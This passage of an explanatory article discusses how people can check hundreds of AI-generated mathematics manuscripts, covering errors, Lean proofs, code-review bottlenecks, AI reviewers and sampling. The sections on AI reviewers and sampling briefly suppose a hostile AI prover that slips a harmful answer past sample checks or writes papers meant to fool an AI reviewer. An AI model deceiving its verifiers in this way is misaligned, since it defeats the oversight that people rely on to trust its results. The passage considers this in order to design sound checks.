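OpenAI published that proof on 6 October as part of a release of 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing.

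OpenAI's staff helped to formalise the proofs of the ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and took responsibility for their correctness. In the larger October release that followed, about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some unformalised results might have faults.

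Without a formal proof, checking a result can take more work than finding it. If a referee needed 40 hours for each manuscript, all 722 would take 28,880 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. Lean proofs would spare the referee most of that work, but somebody would still have to read the statements being proved.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, correcting proofs, hypotheses and citations. It said that its own audit had found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts.

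The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI initially withdrew or revised are about 2 per cent of the total, but this doesn't give the error rate, because nobody had checked most of the others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often it succeeds.

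Opinions on the writing vary. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at gave better credit to earlier work. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in The Conversation's *Matematicalipse* that a senior colleague couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Michael Douglas of Harvard was enthusiastic and thought the release began a new era.

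The release followed some recommendations from an independent group of mathematicians that advises on publishing AI results. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI didn't publish its prompts or the computing time for each problem, which the group had asked for. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group said its involvement was not an endorsement and that publication was only a first step towards human understanding.

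Unread proofs can also contain more than people expect. In December, Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, citing New Scientist, reported that outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, had found that one of OpenAI's papers solved a harder problem than the one the model was working on. The problem concerns how large a logical circuit must be to perform a given task. A proof checker couldn't have detected this.

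### Acting on an answer

On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis, roughly, is that the time needed to solve the hardest satisfiability problems grows exponentially with the number of variables. If true, it would limit how fast algorithms can be for many tasks, including some in computational biology and database management, according to the Hindustan Times. Computer scientists have proved many theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can solve this problem faster than that". If the disproof is right, those theorems remain valid but no longer rule anything out, and researchers who had no part in asking the question could spend years reconsidering the problems one by one.

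In software, people act on answers through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. In July 2026 He and colleagues reported that pull requests at one firm had reached 2.09 times their baseline. If reviewers get no more hours, they can spend slightly less than half as long on each change as before.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. If coding activity rose by the full 180 per cent, each release takes more than twice as much coding as before.

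Slow review could explain this. Suppose a team used to write ten changes a week and review them all, and now writes 28 but can review only 13. After ten weeks, 150 changes are waiting, more than eleven weeks of reviewing. But the same figures could arise if AI systems write longer code for the same feature, or code that programmers later throw away. In that case, faster review would produce few extra releases. The flat downloads suggest that part of the limit is how much software people want.

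A formal proof can shorten a review, because the reviewer can read the specification instead of the code. The reviewer must still judge whether the specification is right and whether the project should have the new feature. Even when an answer is easy to check, much work can remain afterward. For example, maintainers are known to have repaired only a small share of the software flaws that Anthropic reported.

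### Building proofs from reusable parts

Mathematicians save work by proving a lemma once and citing it afterwards. A shared library lets a proof checker do the same, and people need to audit each definition only once. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short because it uses definitions already in the library. Reusing lemmas can also save an enormous amount of machine time, since some proofs would be too long to write out without them.

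Reuse also makes a proof easier to understand if readers already know its parts. An AI system may instead invent thousands of lemmas, and readers then have to learn what each one is for.

A library removes repeated work, but someone has to decide what goes into it. Volunteers review the contributions to Mathlib, and hundreds of manuscripts full of new definitions would add to their queue. The sign error in October also invalidated two manuscripts that were built on the faulty one. If each result in a chain of ten has a 2 per cent chance of a fatal error, the last has about an 18 per cent chance of being unsound. Lean would have rejected the faulty step as written, which is a good reason to formalise a result before others build on it. Even then, an unfaithful definition can go unnoticed and affect every result that uses it.

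### AI reviewers

AI systems can read manuscripts much faster than people, and they could at least decide which ones experts should read first. Suppose 20 of 400 unformalised papers are wrong, and an AI reviewer flags 18 of them along with 38 of the 380 sound ones. If experts read only the flagged papers, they read 56 instead of 400 and miss two of the wrong ones.

That would be a great help in ordinary research. It would be less reassuring against a hostile prover, because the two papers that got through might be the ones it wrote to fool the reviewer. AI verifiers also already catch stronger models' errors less often.

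Experts must also know when to believe the reviewer. When Lee asked ChatGPT about OpenAI's results, it called at least one of the best-known claims a serious hallucination. Only a specialist or a Lean proof could show whether the complaint or the claim was wrong.

AI systems can explain proofs in addition to judging them. Woit reports that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of it. Such explanations may help people understand a proof much faster, but no checker tests whether they describe it correctly. A wrong explanation of a correct theorem does little harm to people who use only the theorem, but more to people who build new arguments on the explanation.

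### Checking a sample

If people check 100 of the 722 manuscripts, chosen at random, and find no errors, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 3 per cent of the 722, or roughly 21 manuscripts, are wrong. This takes about a seventh of the work of checking them all.

Checking a sample of results is a good guide to the rest only if the sample is chosen at random. OpenAI decided which results to formalise, so the 42 per cent with Lean proofs may be the easiest to formalise or the ones it was surest of, and they show little about the rest.

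A sample also shows only how reliable the collection is as a whole, so anyone who wants to use a particular result still has to check it. If a hostile prover put a single harmful answer among the 722, a sample of 100 would include it only about 14 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore suits large numbers of minor answers, such as delivery routes, where a few mistakes do little harm, but it works badly when one wrong answer could be disastrous.

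### Paying for checks, or asking for less

Another proposal is to make whoever produces the answers pay for checking them. The easiest version would bar anyone from releasing a result without a Lean proof. OpenAI plans to formalise more of its October results, and that mostly takes computing, which it can buy. The rule would have delayed more than half of the main results and caught any manuscript whose theorem was false as formally stated.

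Money does less to increase the supply of experts. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops, conferences and programmes on understanding the results, but training a number theorist takes many years, and those who attend will have less time for other work. Payment also raises doubts about independence. According to Infobae, the Association for Human Mathematics has urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and called the release of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power.

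People could also ask an oracle fewer questions. Some of the questions in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suggested the model had posed them itself. A laboratory that asked only questions whose answers somebody planned to use would need far fewer audits. It might also miss surprises like the circuit result, and competitors that asked more questions would announce more results. When OpenAI set up its mathematics advisory group in September, it said the group would not advise on the pace of the company's internal work.
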